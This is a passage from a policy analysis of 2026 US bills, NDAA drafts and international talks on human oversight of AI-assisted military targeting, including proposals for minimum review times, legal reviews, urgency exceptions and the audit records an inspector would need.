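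Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* comes closest to defining human control. It would require that a commander or operator be able to "exercise informed human agency", which includes understanding the situation and being able to stop an attack. But the design rules supporting this would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A second bill, by Kelly and Cotton, would order a study of how AI affects military skills. Kelly's office describes it as a way to protect "human skills that AI cannot replace".

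The House proposal, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, has sponsors from both parties. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after the bill became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026), warned about "rubber-stamp approvals".

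This rule might not have protected the Minab school. The building was in the target database before the Pentagon had Maven, so a commander could have argued that AI had not generated the target. Even if the rule had applied, the outdated record could have counted as the non-AI source. The rule would be much stronger if the second source had to be recent and separate from the first.

### Legal review of systems, not strikes

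The legal reviews in the Senate bills resemble weapons reviews. A lawyer would examine the software before the armed forces used it, but nobody would have to consult a lawyer about each target it proposed. Coons and Reed's bill would require two legal reviews, but a senior official could waive the second if the Pentagon was deploying the system in response to "real-world conflict".

Schiff's bill deals better with changing software because it would require a new review if the algorithms, missions or intended targets changed materially. Maven changed in this way when operators adapted it from video analysis to targeting. But the bill exempts most semi-autonomous weapons from this advance review, including weapons that only suggest targets for a person to choose.

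Coons and Reed's bill has a similar gap. It applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", but it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program on a headquarters computer that recommends buildings to strike could fit either description. Gillibrand's proposal avoids this problem by expressly covering AI used for "target recommendation for lethal operations".

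To require an independent legal review of each strike, Congress would have to decide who appoints the lawyer, who evaluates the lawyer's performance, and whether a commander could overrule the lawyer's objection. It would also have to say whether one signature could cover a whole target list. If the law left this open, a lawyer could approve 1,000 strikes at once and still comply.

### The annual defence bill

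The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. Gillibrand's bill had no other sponsors when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments, according to Defense One.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows Coons and Reed's bill, includes substantial parts of Kelly's, and was accepted by the committee's Republican majority. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls the draft the committee's first move to regulate the technology. Just Security reports that the draft would also require training in how to question and override AI, and would ban the same uses as Slotkin's bill but without the waiver hers includes.

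The same draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. It makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that systems work. The Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A smaller office might struggle to test more systems more thoroughly.

The House version was less detailed but in one respect broader. It would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, which would include decision-support systems. The Pentagon would write most of the rules, however. Just Security found that none of the proposals addressed the pace of AI-supported campaigns.

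The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Negotiators can keep, rewrite or drop sections from either chamber's draft, so the summer drafts show what Congress considered but may differ from what becomes law.

The Pentagon has been pressing for fewer restrictions. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When Anthropic refused to give up its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The policy would leave the length of human review to the law of war, which sets no minimum.

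Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggested in *Questions for Congress* what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

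### Do international proposals reach decision-support systems?

The longest-running talks, held by a United Nations group in Geneva since 2017, are about autonomous weapons and mostly don't cover AI systems that support human decisions. A system like Lavender falls outside their scope because a person makes the final decision, even if that takes only seconds. The group had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but it works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

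The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It calls for legal reviews and for training to reduce automation bias, but it isn't binding and doesn't specify how long human review should take. Human Rights Watch criticises the declaration and similar texts as abstract, and argues that vague talk of "responsibility" can obscure duties states already have.

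A newer UN process also covers decision-support systems. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, states and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI. There, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had adopted several safeguards, including limits on speed and scale that keep systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". These limits are closer to a rule on review time than anything in the Senate bills, but they are an advocacy group's proposal and would be difficult to express as a number.

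After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". If Bessent's description is right, the agreement would cover decision-support systems, but a person who clicked "accept" on every target would still count as involved.

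### The case for and against a legal minimum

A fixed minimum review time would at least be clearer than a standard of "appropriate" judgement, which lawyers can dispute for years. A log can show whether a reviewer had ten minutes. Junior staff could also cite the minimum when a superior demands more targets, as the Israeli officer B. said his did.

The rule would also limit the pace of a campaign, since a commander who wanted to strike more targets would need more reviewers. That might be its main benefit, because it would make commanders think about staffing before a war starts.

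Reviewers could most easily evade the rule by leaving a file open for ten minutes while doing something else. The minimum could also become the normal review time, even for a building that needs an hour of review. A rule about evidence, such as the House bill's requirement for a second source, is harder to satisfy by waiting.

Commanders could also call more targets urgent to qualify for an exception. Any workable rule would need one for real emergencies, and some of the Senate bills already exempt systems that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The American task force in Syria claimed self-defence for about 80 per cent of its strikes, which shows how broadly commanders can use such an exception. Schiff's bill removes a defensive system's exemption from advance review if the system would operate over a densely populated area. Congress could restrict an exception for urgent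 strikes in the same way.

An inspector could detect widespread abuse by checking a random sample of urgent strikes. If *f* is the share of urgent claims that are false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false claim is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 20 per cent of the claims are false, an inspector who checks a sample of 20 has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If 5 per cent are false, the chance is 64 per cent, and the inspector would need to check about 60 claims to raise it to 95 per cent. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a false claim, which would be hard without a record of what the commander knew at the time.

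Another problem is that disclosing a minimum review time could help mobile targets escape. If an enemy knows that every strike takes at least ten minutes to approve, a launcher crew can fire and leave after eight. Congress could classify the minimum for mobile targets, but then the public couldn't tell whether it was ten minutes or ten seconds. Buildings can't move, so a public minimum for strikes on them would reveal much less that an enemy could use.

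Opponents can also point out that an enemy may ignore the rule. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of Coons and Reed's bill, argues that failing to match China's and Russia's investment in military AI "risks ceding decisive military advantage". This is a serious argument against delaying strikes on missiles that are about to launch, but a much weaker one against delaying strikes on fixed buildings. The duty to protect civilians also still applies when the other side breaks the law.

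A minimum review requirement may be hardest to enforce. No international inspector can demand a state's targeting files, and armed forces usually investigate themselves. Congress can demand reports and withhold money, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released even the Minab findings that lawmakers demanded. If only the command itself could check compliance, the requirement would add little to the existing duty to take feasible precautions.

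### What records would an inspector need?

Schiff's and Kelly's bills both require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, detailed enough to review compliance later. Gillibrand's bill requires logs that can support an investigation. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what those records must contain.

| Record | What it would help an inspector find out |
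|---|---|
| When each person opened, worked on and closed the file | Whether the review window was real |
| The software's version, recommendation and confidence | Whether AI proposed the target, and whether staff changed its answer |
| Which images and reports each person opened, and their dates | Whether anyone looked at new evidence |
| Every warning, and who overrode it and why | Whether commanders bypassed checks |
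| What the lawyer saw and advised | Whether the lawyer could have spotted the problem |
| The reason for calling a target urgent | Whether the strike could have waited |
| Targets that reviewers rejected | Whether review ever changes the result |
| What the strike hit, including later reports of civilian deaths | Which approvals were mistakes |

Nobody could enforce a special rule for AI-generated targets unless the records separated software predictions from human findings, which Israeli intelligence reports reportedly did not.

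Some false records would be easy to catch. If a reviewer logged ten minutes on each of 120 files in one twelve-hour shift, the total would be 20 hours, which is possible only if the reviewer had several files open at once. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would be harder to fake, though it wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read them.

The records would also need to be stored outside the command that ordered the strikes, in a system that shows when anyone has altered them. The Pentagon could publish summary figures, such as the typical review time for fixed buildings and the share of targets that commanders called urgent, without naming any target. It could delay publication until the figures would no longer help an enemy.

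Kelly's bill would add a central store of reports on failures and near misses, including cases where AI chose the wrong target, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The bill asks the Pentagon to model the store on aviation safety reporting, which generally protects people who admit their own errors. Reviewers might stop reporting near misses if inspectors used those reports to punish them, so the Pentagon would probably need to keep voluntary reports separate from the automatic logs it uses for enforcement.
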